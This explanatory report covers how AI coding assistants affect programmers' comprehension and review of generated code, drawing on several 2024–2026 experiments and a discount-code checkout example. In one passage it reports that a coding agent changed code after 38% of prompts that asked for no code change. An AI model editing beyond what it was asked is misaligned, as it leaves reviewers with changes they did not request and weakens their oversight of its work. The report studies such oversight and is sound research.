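# How AI coding assistants affect people's ability to review generated code

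## What a reviewer needs to know, and what a testable increment is

In code review, a person reads a proposed change to a program and decides whether to accept it. In the 1970s this meant formal inspections, meetings in which a group went through code line by line. Many teams now use a lighter process called modern code review, which *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) defines as informal, tool-based and regular.

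An AI coding assistant is any AI tool that writes or changes code for a programmer. People still review the code it produces, even though no person wrote it. It is unclear whether they still know enough to review it well. One common proposal for keeping them informed is to have the assistant work in small steps, each with its own test.

### Diffs, pull requests and tests

Take an online shop that wants its checkout to accept discount codes. Somewhere in the shop's code, a line adds up the order. A reviewer of the change might see this:

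```diff
- total = goods + shipping
+ total = goods - discount(goods, code) + shipping
```

A diff shows the lines that a change adds, marked with a plus sign, and the lines it removes, marked with a minus sign. The reviewer doesn't see the rest of the program without looking for it.

A diff usually reaches its reviewer inside a pull request, a proposed change that a programmer submits for review before it joins the shared code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request on that site contains a conversation with the description and comments, the history of the change, the results of automated checks, and the diff. Reviewers comment on particular lines, the author revises the change, and somebody eventually merges or rejects it.

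Many of the automated checks are tests. A test runs part of the program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. A unit test does this for a narrow part, typically a single class or method, according to Google's book on engineering practice. The book recommends one test for each behaviour, meaning a guarantee about how the system responds to certain inputs in a certain state. Programmers often phrase these guarantees with "given", "when" and "then". For example, given a basket with €50 of goods and €5 of shipping, when the customer enters a valid 10% code, then the total is €50. A program that also took 10% off the shipping would produce €49.50 and fail the test.

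### Two people who check generated code

The directing programmer instructs the assistant and checks its code first. The second reviewer is a colleague, or the maintainer of a shared project, who did not direct the assistant. A person working alone has no second reviewer.

In ordinary review, too, two people read the diff, first the author before sending it and then the reviewer. Google's *Small CLs*, a guide to keeping changes small (a "CL", or changelist, is Google's name for a proposed change), reminds authors that they have known their code since they began writing it, while "the reviewer often has no context". That advice assumes that the author wrote the code. A directing programmer who typed one sentence about discount codes and got 600 lines back is much closer to the reviewer's position. They know what they asked for, which helps, but they may know nothing yet about the code they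 received.

The tools took about four years to put programmers in this position. GitHub Copilot, released in June 2021, suggested the next lines or a whole function inside the editor. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that a person had to accept every suggestion explicitly, so each few lines got some kind of check, however careless. Chat assistants followed with ChatGPT in November 2022. They wrote longer pieces in a separate window, and *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes how the developer had to carry everything over into their own environment. Copying and pasting was tedious, but it meant that a person decided where each piece went.

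From 2023, editors such as Cursor removed the need to copy code. The assistant read and wrote the project's files directly, and the developer reviewed and tested the result. *Vibe Coding* (2026) treats this as the first of two historical shifts and dates the second to 2024 and 2025, when coding agents became practical. A coding agent edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results by itself. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent reads the codebase, plans a multi-step change, runs compilers and tests, and uses the results to refine its output. By the time a person reviews the code, it may have gone through several drafts that nobody saw.

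*Agentic Education* (2026) calls this a move from driver to reviewer. Engineers surveyed by Vella and Blincoe in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reported a similar shift from creating code towards verifying it. "Supervision" describes the new role better than "review", which is only one part of it. The programmer directing the assistant also sets the task, watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong.

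Developers can skip the review. *Vibe Coding* cites the developer Steinberger, who describes running about a hundred agents at once on one codebase without stopping to read their code.

### The questions a review has to answer

In *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review* (2018), Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues sorted the questions reviewers asked in three open-source projects into seven kinds of information need. For this report, most of these needs can be reduced to three questions.

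A reviewer needs to know why the change exists. Suppose the shop wants to give one discount to each person who signs up for its newsletter. A reviewer who knows this will look for a limit on repeated use, but code without one looks complete to someone who has only the title "Add discount codes".

A reviewer also needs to know what surrounds the change. The shop has a refund function in a file that the change doesn't touch. If that function refunds list prices, a customer can buy €50 of goods for €45, return them and receive €50. Every line in the diff may be correct, because the defect is in how the new code interacts with the old. Only someone who knows that refunds exist, and roughly how they work, will think to check. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) makes the general point that understanding a change requires knowledge the change doesn't contain. According to earlier research summarised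 in *CG-Diff* (2026), this question tends to be harder to answer than the first. Review tools show changed lines well but are poor at showing how those lines relate to the rest of the program.

Judging whether the code is correct looks like the main task of review, and it depends on the other two questions. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) describes how reviewers form an idea of what a good version of the change would look like and then compare the code with it. A reviewer with no such idea can still check that the code is consistent with itself, and can catch a misspelt name or a missing bracket, but cannot tell that a rule is missing. Several other needs in the catalogue of Pascarella and colleagues also belong under this question, such as knowing whether a different solution would be better and whether some part of the change is unnecessary.

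*Code Review as Decision-Making* (Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025) models a review as an orientation phase, in which the reviewer establishes context and rationale, followed by an analytical phase of understanding, assessing and deciding what to do next. In this model, the reviewer needs to understand the change before reaching a verdict. A reviewer can still approve a change without understanding it, and the pull request won't show that this happened.

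### General skill and comprehension

Reviewers draw on two kinds of knowledge that are easy to confuse. One is general skill with a language or library, such as knowing how dates compare in Python or what a database does when two customers redeem the same voucher code in the same second. This skill carries over from project to project. The other is comprehension, which here means knowing what a particular piece of code contains, why it is there and how it behaves. Comprehension doesn't carry over, so understanding the shop's refund function doesn't help a reviewer at another shop.

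Google's review process separates the two by requiring three approvals for a change. Another engineer confirms that the code is appropriate and does what its author claims. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. Someone with certified "readability" in the programming language confirms that the code follows the language's style and best practices. One person often fills more than one of these roles, but Google grants them separately, so being certified in Java doesn't make an engineer an owner of the payments directory.

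The distinction matters for coding assistants because a developer could keep or gain general skill without understanding a particular piece of generated code. A senior engineer may let an agent write the discount feature and lose no general skill, yet not understand the result at all. A beginner might learn a good deal about Python from reading generated code without learning how this checkout works.

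Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) is the classic argument that comprehension cannot simply be written down and handed over. Naur held that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the program text is secondary. By "theory" he meant the knowledge that lets a person do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of code corresponds to and why each piece is as it is. They can also respond sensibly to a demand for change, because they see which existing facility the new demand resembles.

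His main example concerns two groups working on compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a machine can run. Group B wanted to extend group A's compiler, and had its full annotated text, extensive design documents and personal advice from A. In several major proposals, B nevertheless ignored facilities that were already built into the compiler's structure and discussed at length in the documents. B instead added patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. The members of A spotted these cases immediately and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. They were able to review B's proposals well because they had the theory of the compiler.

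Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running, and that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". Taken literally, this seems too strong, and in the same passage he allowed that an attempt at revival might succeed at a high cost, with a theory that differs from the original. The weaker claim that recovering a theory from finished text is slow and leaves gaps is enough here. If so, generated code raises a case Naur had no reason to consider, in which a program works on its first day but no person has ever held its theory.

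### One feature, built twice

In one-shot generation, the directing programmer asks for the whole discount feature at once and checks only the finished result, a single change of 600 lines. The alternative is to ask for it in testable increments. A testable increment is a change small enough to state one expected behaviour, with a check that shows whether the behaviour is there. The feature might come apart like this, for a basket with €50 of goods and €5 of shipping unless the table gives another:

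| Increment | Expected behaviour | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The checkout refuses an unknown code | Enter a made-up code: the total stays at €55 and an error appears |
| 2 | A valid code takes 10% off the goods | Enter a valid code: the total is €50 |
| 3 | The checkout refuses an expired code | Enter a code that ended yesterday: the total stays at €55 |
| 4 | Each customer can use a code once | Order a second time with the same code: the total stays at €55 |
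| 5 | A code needs at least €30 of goods | Enter a valid code with €20 of goods: the total stays at €25 |
| 6 | The confirmation email shows the discount | Order with a valid code: the email lists €5 off |

Each increment is about 100 lines, including its test. According to Google's guide, 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 is usually too large, so the one-shot version is big but not extreme.

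*Work in small steps*, Flavio Copes' lesson for programmers who use AI, is the model for this way of splitting. Copes considers a step small enough if it has a single expected result and a check to prove it, the programmer can read every line of the diff properly, and reversing it would leave other finished work intact. He sets no limit on lines or files. He advises splitting by behaviour and warns against splitting by technical layer, with all the database work first and all the web pages last, because users would see nothing working after the first layer. For bug fixes, he also has the programmer run the new test before the fix and watch it fail, because a test that passes beforehand does not reproduce the bug.

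Suppose the assistant reverses the expiry rule, so the code refuses a discount whose end date is in the future. In increment 3, that condition is nearly all the programmer has to read, and its test fails. In the 600-line version, it is one line among many. Harold, in *In Praise of Small Pull Requests*, uses much the same example, a reversed condition in a change to 40 files, and asks whether the reader would notice it. The one-shot version could also include all six tests, and one of them would fail there too. The two versions would then differ in when the programmer meets each behaviour and how much else they have to look at.

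A small change is not always a testable increment. For example, a 100-line change that only adds columns to a database has no behaviour to check. An agent can also build an entire feature in one run and then split it into six pull requests, each depending on the one before (GitHub calls these stacked pull requests). For the second reviewer, this may work as well as a feature built in six increments, but the programmer directing the agent was not involved as each part was built.

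The table doesn't include the refund problem, so all six tests can pass while customers collect €5 on every return. Naur gives a reason to expect this kind of gap when he writes that a theory "has no inherent division into parts and no inherent ordering". A programmer may understand each of the six increments without understanding the checkout as a whole.

### Four links

The argument that testable increments keep programmers able to review code depends on four claims, any of which could be false even if the other three are true.

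1. Increments make the programmer engage with the code. They have to say beforehand what each step should do, then read a diff short enough to read. This fails if the programmer sees a passing test, types "continue" and does the same five more times.
2. Engagement builds knowledge, above all comprehension. This fails if following along merely feels like understanding, or if the programmer learns the pieces and never how they fit together.
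3. Knowledge improves review quality, which means finding more of the real defects, raising fewer false alarms and reaching the right verdict. This fails if a programmer who has followed the assistant for six steps has also absorbed its mistaken assumptions. It fails in a different way if the knowledge stays with the directing programmer while the second reviewer makes the decision.
4. The gain exceeds the time spent. Six rounds of prompting, waiting and reading take longer than one. This fails if a single careful reading of the finished change would have caught the same defects.

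Increments could also improve review without the first two links, because 100 lines are easier to read than 600. This is probably the main way they help the second reviewer, who was not there during the work. An experiment that compared only the share of defects found with increments and with one-shot generation could not show whether any improvement came from reviewers being better informed or from having less to read.

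## What programmers understand after an assistant has written the code

Two recent experiments measured what programmers know after an assistant has written code for them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) measured general skill by testing programmers on a library that was new to them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) measured comprehension by testing students on the program they had just handed in. Neither team asked participants to work in testable increments, so the results are only indirect evidence about that practice.

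### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a server. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Shen did the research as a fellow there. More than half of the participants (29) had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes the group as mostly junior.

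Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. A random half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write the full solution if asked. The control group had only the instructions and web search. All participants then took a quiz without AI, with 14 questions worth 27 points on seven concepts from the tasks. They had to find bugs, read code and answer conceptual questions. The quiz left out writing code because programmers can easily fix syntax errors with a search.

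In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the control group used AI even though they weren't supposed to. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

In the main experiment, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average than the control group (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.010). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, about 5.6 points here. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the control group would outscore a random member of the AI group about 70% of the time. The control group may have started slightly ahead, since six of its members had a perfect score on a short test of asynchronous programming beforehand, compared with three in the AI group. But the AI group was faster in the warm-up exercise, and adjusting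 for warm-up time barely changes the result (d = 0.725).

About 15 percentage points is a safer figure for the gap than the 17% Shen and Tamkin report, because their difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is 15.4 percentage points. Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% and 67%, which would be a gap of about 4.6 points, but the description of its chart gives about 50% and 65%, which fits 4.15. The 17% isn't a relative drop either, because falling from 65% to 50% means losing almost a quarter of the score. The paper's revised version lists corrections to a table and a link, but not to this figure. The conclusion is the same with either figure.

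People with the assistant took about 23 minutes and those without it about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.391). Four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with the assistant finished it, so the 35-minute limit may make the time saving look smaller than it was. Some people also spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

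The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading, in an analysis that Shen and Tamkin had not registered in advance. They attribute the debugging gap to practice. The median participant ran into three errors during the tasks in the control group and one in the group with the assistant. Some of these errors, such as calling an asynchronous function without waiting for its result, involved concepts tested in the quiz. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment randomised access to the assistant, not the number of errors people had to fix.

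### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant into six patterns:

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
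| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| AI delegation | Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative AI debugging | Had the assistant fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the upper three patterns averaged about 69%, slightly above the control group, while the twelve in the lower three averaged about 33%. If we take these averages at face value, the assistant did no harm to people who used it to understand what they were doing.

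*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that people chose their own pattern, and Anthropic makes no causal claim about the patterns. A programmer who already half understands asynchronous code can ask a good conceptual question and then fix the errors alone, while one who is lost may well paste the next error message into the chat. The ranking could therefore partly reflect what people knew beforehand. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people.

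The four people in the bottom row went back to the assistant between 5 and 15 times, yet they were both the slowest and the lowest-scoring. This counts against the idea that working in small steps is enough to keep people engaged. The two top scorers worked much more like those who generated the code in one shot, but they asked about the code afterwards. Among everyone with the assistant, the number of queries had no clear relation to the score (r = −0.22, p = 0.293), but people with a larger share of debugging requests tended to score lower (r = −0.41, p = 0.043). Typing out the generated code instead of pasting it made no notable difference. If the patterns reflect a real effect of behaviour, what people ask probably matters more than how many times they ask.

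### Understanding one's own program

Balepur and colleagues gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. The students worked in three files, one each for the page's structure, its style and the game's logic.

Each student was randomly assigned one of two assistants, both running GPT-4.1. The agent edited the student's files directly, displayed its edits as diffs to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The chatbot couldn't see the student's code and gave only short answers and generic snippets of at most five lines, so its users had to write the program themselves. The chatbot users were the control group, so the experiment compares two kinds of AI help rather than comparing AI help with no AI. Balepur and colleagues chose this design partly because people in no-AI groups often cheat.

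The agent's users met more of the 15 requirements for the game and finished sooner. Then came a surprise, a set of 12 questions about the code they had submitted. Every student had a different program, so a language model (GPT-5.2) wrote the questions from each student's own files, in two kinds:

- Recall questions. Some listed names of functions and page elements, a few real and a few invented, and the student had to pick out the real ones. Others displayed two snippets that do the same thing, of which only one was in the student's program.
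- Reasoning questions. The model filled in fixed templates with pieces of the student's code. For the function that draws the board, for example, one question asked what it is for, and another asked what would happen if its loop left out the last row.

Students couldn't look at their code while answering, apart from the snippets in the questions. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

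| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| What is this snippet for? | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Across the four rows, the agent's users averaged about 0.67 and the chatbot's about 0.84. The gap is largest for recognising one's own snippet, where the agent's users scored only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

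That gap is probably the least important one for review, though, because a reviewer has the code on the screen and doesn't need to remember it. The result on the questions about purpose is more worrying, because the agent's users did worse even with the snippet displayed. The questions about a change also displayed the snippet, and they come closest to what a reviewer does when working out the effect of an edited line. The groups did equally well on those. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that the agent's users may have understood how the website behaved without understanding its code.

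A language model wrote the questions, which is an obvious weak point, so Balepur and colleagues checked them in several ways. Two students who tried to answer sample recall questions without having seen the code scored 0.38, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the wording didn't give the answers away. Chatbot users had less complete games, which might have led to easier questions, but the gap in comprehension remained after adjusting for completeness. It is harder to rule out that part of the gap comes from time spent with the code, regardless of who typed it. The agent's users had spent less time with their code and had more of it to know (their game logic averaged 125 lines, against 83 for chatbot users). If time does explain part of the gap, increments could improve comprehension mainly by making people spend longer on the task, and the gain has to outweigh that extra time.

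Before the task, the students took a short quiz on web programming. Students with higher quiz scores built more accurate games if they used the chatbot, but not if they used the agent. In both groups, quiz scores predicted comprehension. A colleague who receives a working program from someone who used an agent can therefore infer very little about how well that person understands it.

### Review habits and prior skill

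The agent's users could handle its edits in four ways, and Balepur and colleagues compared the comprehension of the students who used each. A student with several habits counts in several rows:

| What the student did with the agent's edits | Students | Comprehension | Prior skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed the next prompt, which accepted them automatically | 6 | 0.615 | 0.603 |
| Changed them by hand or rejected them | 15 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
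| Accepted all files with one click | 20 | 0.664 | 0.669 |
| Accepted them file by file | 7 | 0.777 | 0.714 |

Students who accepted edits file by file scored 0.16 higher on comprehension than those who accepted them by sending the next prompt. They had scored 0.11 higher on the quiz beforehand. In Balepur and colleagues' regression on these students, each point of prior skill was associated with about half a point of comprehension, so prior skill would account for roughly 0.06 of the 0.16, or a third. The rest could come from careful review, or from something the quiz doesn't measure, such as how much a student cared. With 27 agent users in total, Balepur and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory. Even the students who reviewed file by file scored below the average of the chatbot users, who had written their own code.

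Asking for explanations wasn't associated with high scores here, unlike in the Trio experiment. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 0.635, the lowest of four prompting styles, while the nine who referred to specific code in their requests averaged 0.743. The paper's example of an explanation request is to explain the whole project "first", so some of these students may have asked about the starter files before the agent had written any code to explain.

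### Why the extension task came out close

After the questions, the students had 20 minutes to extend their own game by adding a second way to win, colouring the symbols and building a reset button. Everyone now had only the chatbot. The agent's users did about as well as the others, although they knew less about their code. They scored an estimated 0.038 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, or about half a rule in a 12-rule marking scheme, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.712).

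Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that nearly cancel out. They fitted a path model, a set of regressions that splits the effect of the agent into separate routes. The agent's users gained about 0.18, or two rules, from starting with better code, and lost about 0.20, or slightly more than two rules, from weaker comprehension. The remaining 0.07 went through neither route.

The explanation makes sense, but it rests on more assumptions than the comparison of comprehension scores. The experiment assigned the assistant at random, but not comprehension, so the model's estimate is valid only if nothing else, such as diligence, raises both comprehension and success at the extension. The model adjusts only for scores on the web programming quiz. "About as well" is also imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval runs from two rules worse to almost three rules better.

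### Skill loss and weak comprehension

Neither experiment showed programmers losing skills. The participants who used an assistant with Trio gained less of a skill they had never had. The students with the agent may have kept everything they knew about web programming but not known this program. Whether people lose old skills over years of using assistants is a separate question.

The remedies also differ. A programmer who doesn't understand the online shop's checkout code well can fix that by taking the time to read the refund function. Reading the diff slowly won't help a programmer who never learned how databases handle simultaneous requests, because they won't think to check for them.

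The two problems may make each other worse, since prior skill predicted comprehension with either assistant. People who learn less from a task now might understand less of the code they review later. This is a guess, because both experiments lasted a couple of hours at most.

### Looking for planted errors

Neither experiment counted defects caught in review, and both teams infer the danger to oversight from quiz scores. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) came closer to measuring review. Its 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method by hand, produced another with a chat assistant and only read the description of a third. After making sure that both finished methods passed their tests, the experimenters planted four errors in each, such as a reversed condition or a number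 off by one. They also planted five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants then had to find the errors without running the code or using AI.

| Code | Errors found | Average time | Wrong markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Produced with the assistant | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

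Oertel and colleagues combined speed and success by calculating the time per error found. People needed more time per error in generated code than in their own code (p = 0.043), but much less than in code they had not seen before (p < 0.001). The number of errors found in self-written and generated code differed by a third of an error per person. The assistant had cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15.

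These numbers qualify the idea that a programmer who directs an assistant is much like a second reviewer. When people had prompted for a single method and got it to work, their understanding of it was closer to an author's than to a stranger's. Several participants expected the gap in understanding between generated and self-written code to grow with the size of the task, which seems likely, but the experiment didn't test it.

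A bigger problem with treating this as a test of review is that the participants had already seen a correct version of the code. They attributed 59% of the errors they found in their own code, and 34% of those they found in the generated code, to remembering the original. A person reviewing an assistant's mistake has no correct original to remember. If the assistant's first draft reverses the expiry rule for discount codes, a programmer who remembers that draft perfectly will remember the reversed rule. The experiment measures how well people notice changes to familiar code, which overlaps with review but is easier in that they may remember the correct version.

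Oertel and colleagues found that people who relied more on the assistant took longer to find each error. This held whether reliance was measured by how much of the final code came straight from the assistant or by how much of the task description people had copied into their prompts. The result agrees with the Trio experiment, where people who delegated to the assistant scored low, but in both studies people chose for themselves how to work with it.

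Some evidence suggests that programmers can tell how well they understand generated code, which slightly eases the worry that following along in increments merely feels like understanding. Participants who rated their understanding of a solution higher also found errors faster, and the students' ratings in the web game experiment tracked their scores. But 18 of 33 participants in the Java experiment gave their own code and the generated code the same rating, so this awareness is fairly coarse.

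### Replications, professionals and objections

In most other experiments, better results with AI didn't come with better understanding, but findings differ on whether understanding got worse. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 55 programming students with and without AI. The AI group scored higher on the coding tasks (0.89 against 0.69) but lower on a quiz about them right afterwards (0.41 against 0.53). Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add two features to an unfamiliar application, the first without GitHub Copilot and the second with it. With Copilot, the first part of the work took half as long. Comprehension of the existing code was 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference well within chance (p = 0.59), but a study of 15 people could easily miss a moderate harm or benefit. The students had also already worked on the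 application when they got Copilot, which should have raised their second score.

There is contrary evidence from outside programming. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found in a supervised trial with 211 people that access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who used the assistant to explain concepts. This fits the better half of the six patterns and makes it seem unlikely that AI always prevents learning.

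A serious objection to the Trio result is that participants were rushed. They received a flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as they could. One wrote afterwards that the time limit had changed how they divided their time between building mental models and getting code done. Shen and Tamkin accept that people would have more reason to learn a library they needed for their job, but argue that deadlines at work also push junior developers to put speed ahead of learning. The gap appeared even though participants knew, according to Anthropic, that a quiz was coming.

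The models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are also far behind what programmers use at the end of 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to make the effect larger because people who use them take even less part in the work, and the web game experiment gives this some support. Oertel and colleagues think a better model could help or hinder understanding. People may learn less because they have fewer corrections to make, but the code may also be easier to understand because it is closer to what they expect.

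There is little evidence on professionals using more recent agents. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, watched ten experienced web developers use GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. They scored each developer's explanations of the first two tasks from 0 to 14. One developer passed 112 of 136 tests but scored 0, saying "I didn't really look at any files." Another passed only 31 tests but scored 10. Among the other eight, those who passed more tests tended to explain the work better. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether the agent reduced anyone's understanding. It does show that an experienced professional can deliver mostly working code with an agent and be unable to explain any of it.

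## Working with an assistant step by step

A programmer who works in testable increments repeats the same loop for each one. Take the third increment of the discount feature, in which the checkout refuses an expired code. Every part of the loop gives the programmer a chance to learn something, and every part also lets them click through without thinking:

| Step | What the programmer could learn | How to click through |
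|---|---|---|
| Choose one behaviour | How the feature divides up, and which behaviours depend on others | Let the assistant plan the steps and type "next" |
| Agree the check | What "expired" means, for example whether a code still works on its last day | Approve whatever test the assistant proposes |
| Let the assistant write | Which files the assistant opens and where it puts the rule | Do something else until it finishes |
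| Run the check | Whether the total stays at €55, and why the test failed before | Look for the word "passed" |
| Read the diff | How the code compares the dates and what other code it calls | Scroll to the bottom |
| Accept or correct | Whether they can explain a mistake well enough to get it fixed | Accept, or paste the error message back |

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes traditional test-driven development as a loop in which a developer writes a failing test, writes the minimal code to pass it and then tidies up. The loop predates AI assistants, and a developer who follows it by hand can hardly avoid thinking about how the code should behave. An assistant can write both the test and the code, so a programmer who accepts everything it writes no longer has to work out that behaviour.

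Watching the test fail first is easy to skip or fake. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes declaring that tests come first from running the failing test. It also separates failures caused by a test that doesn't compile, a broken environment, and the missing behaviour. If the expiry test fails because the shop's test database isn't running, the programmer learns nothing about expiry, and they will only notice this if they read the error message.

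Agreeing on the check and reading the diff are probably the programmer's two best chances to learn. Agreeing on the check requires deciding what the feature should do, and reading the diff is the only step that requires looking at how the finished code does it. A programmer who skips both can still finish all six increments with all six tests passing.

### Professionals who split up their own issues

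In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 professional developers at Microsoft use Cursor's coding agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In sessions of about an hour, the developers worked on 33 open issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, in open-source projects they had already contributed to. Some gave the agent the whole issue to solve. Others divided the issue into sub-tasks themselves and moved on only when they were satisfied with the last one. The sub-tasks didn't each need a test, so they weren't necessarily testable on their own.

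Developers solved 83% of the issues they approached incrementally and 38% of those they tried to solve in one shot. The counts were probably 10 of 12 and 6 of 16, inferred from these percentages and the total of 16 solved issues. An issue counted as solved if the developer was satisfied with the patch, but six of the 16 solved issues still needed some configuration or testing. Kumar and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was small and the study exploratory.

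A bigger problem is that the developers chose their own strategy. One of them trusted the agent with self-contained issues and gave it more direction on issues that touched several parts of the code. If others did the same, the incremental group had harder issues, which makes its lead more impressive. But dividing an issue into sensible sub-tasks takes some understanding of the code, so the people who worked incrementally may have known more about it. They gave the agent expert knowledge, such as a project's conventions, in 64% of their requests for code, compared with 47% for the others. Developers who supplied such knowledge solved 14 of 22 issues, while those who supplied none solved 2 of 7.

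The study measured whether developers solved issues, not what they knew afterwards. One clue about their knowledge is that those who worked incrementally read existing code in 15 of 18 issues, compared with 9 of 15 for the others. They also wrote more prompts per issue (11 against 7). The reading may have left them better informed, or they may have been people who read code anyway.

Developers usually watched the agent work, and they looked at the diff after 67% of the responses that changed code. A researcher was observing them, so that figure may be lower in ordinary use. The agent also sometimes went beyond the request, changing code after 38% of the prompts that asked for no code change. A programmer who asks for one behaviour may therefore have to reject parts of the diff to keep the change small.

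The sessions took place in early 2025, and most of the developers had never used Cursor. A stronger agent will solve more issues from a single prompt, so the gap in success rates is probably a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The gap also isn't direct evidence about how well people review generated code.

### Data analysis in steps, in phases or all at once

An older experiment assigned the size of the steps instead of letting people choose. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, built three tools for analysing data with AI:

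- The conversational tool solved the whole task and then took follow-up requests.
- The stepwise tool solved one step at a time. At each step it displayed its assumptions and the matching code, and the user could edit both before going on.
- The phasewise tool divided the whole task into its assumptions about the data, a plan and the code, all of them editable.

Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two tasks with each of the three tools, in varying order. The researchers had altered the tasks so that the AI would make two mistakes in each unless the user stepped in. One task, for example, asked for the most popular dramas with only one genre, and the AI treated "Unknown" as a genre. Participants knew they were supposed to find mistakes. If they said they were done while a mistake remained, the experimenter gave them a hint.

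| Tool | Hints needed for missed mistakes | Tasks not completed (of 36) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational | 13 | 1 | 9 min 3 s |
| Phasewise | 10 | 2 | 10 min 58 s |
| Stepwise | 8 | 4 | 9 min 48 s |

People felt significantly more in control with the stepwise and phasewise tools, and they found it easier to check the results. The difference in hints also favored these tools, but it was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.606). So were the differences in time, which was measured only roughly because participants were thinking aloud. With so few tasks, the experiment could easily miss a real drop from 13 missed mistakes to 8. It does establish that feeling in control isn't evidence of better checking. Kazemitabaar and colleagues leave measuring actual control to future work.

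The participants' comments suggest that working step by step can either encourage or discourage checking. One said it led them to reflect more and verify each block. Another "felt less need for validation" at the end because they had inspected every step. That would be reasonable if every mistake were visible within a single step, but the shop's refund problem isn't.

The stepwise tool also had drawbacks. Several people disliked not knowing what the next step would be. Changing an early step made the tool regenerate everything after it, which wiped out later edits, so some people avoided going back. A programmer who realises at increment 5 that increment 2 rests on a wrong assumption could be similarly tempted not to fix it.

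### Assistants that leave part of the thinking to the user

The chatbot in the web game experiment left students to write the program themselves. Other researchers have deliberately designed assistants with similar limits.

Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, tested LeetCoach, an assistant for programming exercises that refuses to give full solutions. It breaks a problem into steps and asks the student how they would approach each one. In a pilot, 19 students solved three problems on the same topic in about ten minutes each, with LeetCoach available only for the second. The nine novices passed more test cases on the third problem than on the first, but the gain was not statistically significant, and without a control group, practice could explain it. Both novices and advanced students made slightly more debugging attempts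 while they had the assistant, perhaps because they had to think for themselves, or because the researchers had deliberately made the second problem harder. Sapoglu and Mohamed (2026), in *Learning, Not Just Coding*, describe an assistant similar to LeetCoach, but tested it only on simulated learners.

Some of the researchers who built the data analysis tools also ran a much larger comparison. In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) designed seven ways of making students work before they could use generated code. The two most relevant here are "Lead-and-Reveal" and "Trace-and-Predict". In Lead-and-Reveal, the AI asks what the next step should do and reveals the corresponding line only after the student answers. In Trace-and-Predict, the student sees all the code at once, goes through it with a sample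 input and predicts the values of variables along the way. Other techniques had students type over the code, put scrambled lines in order or find errors the AI had inserted.

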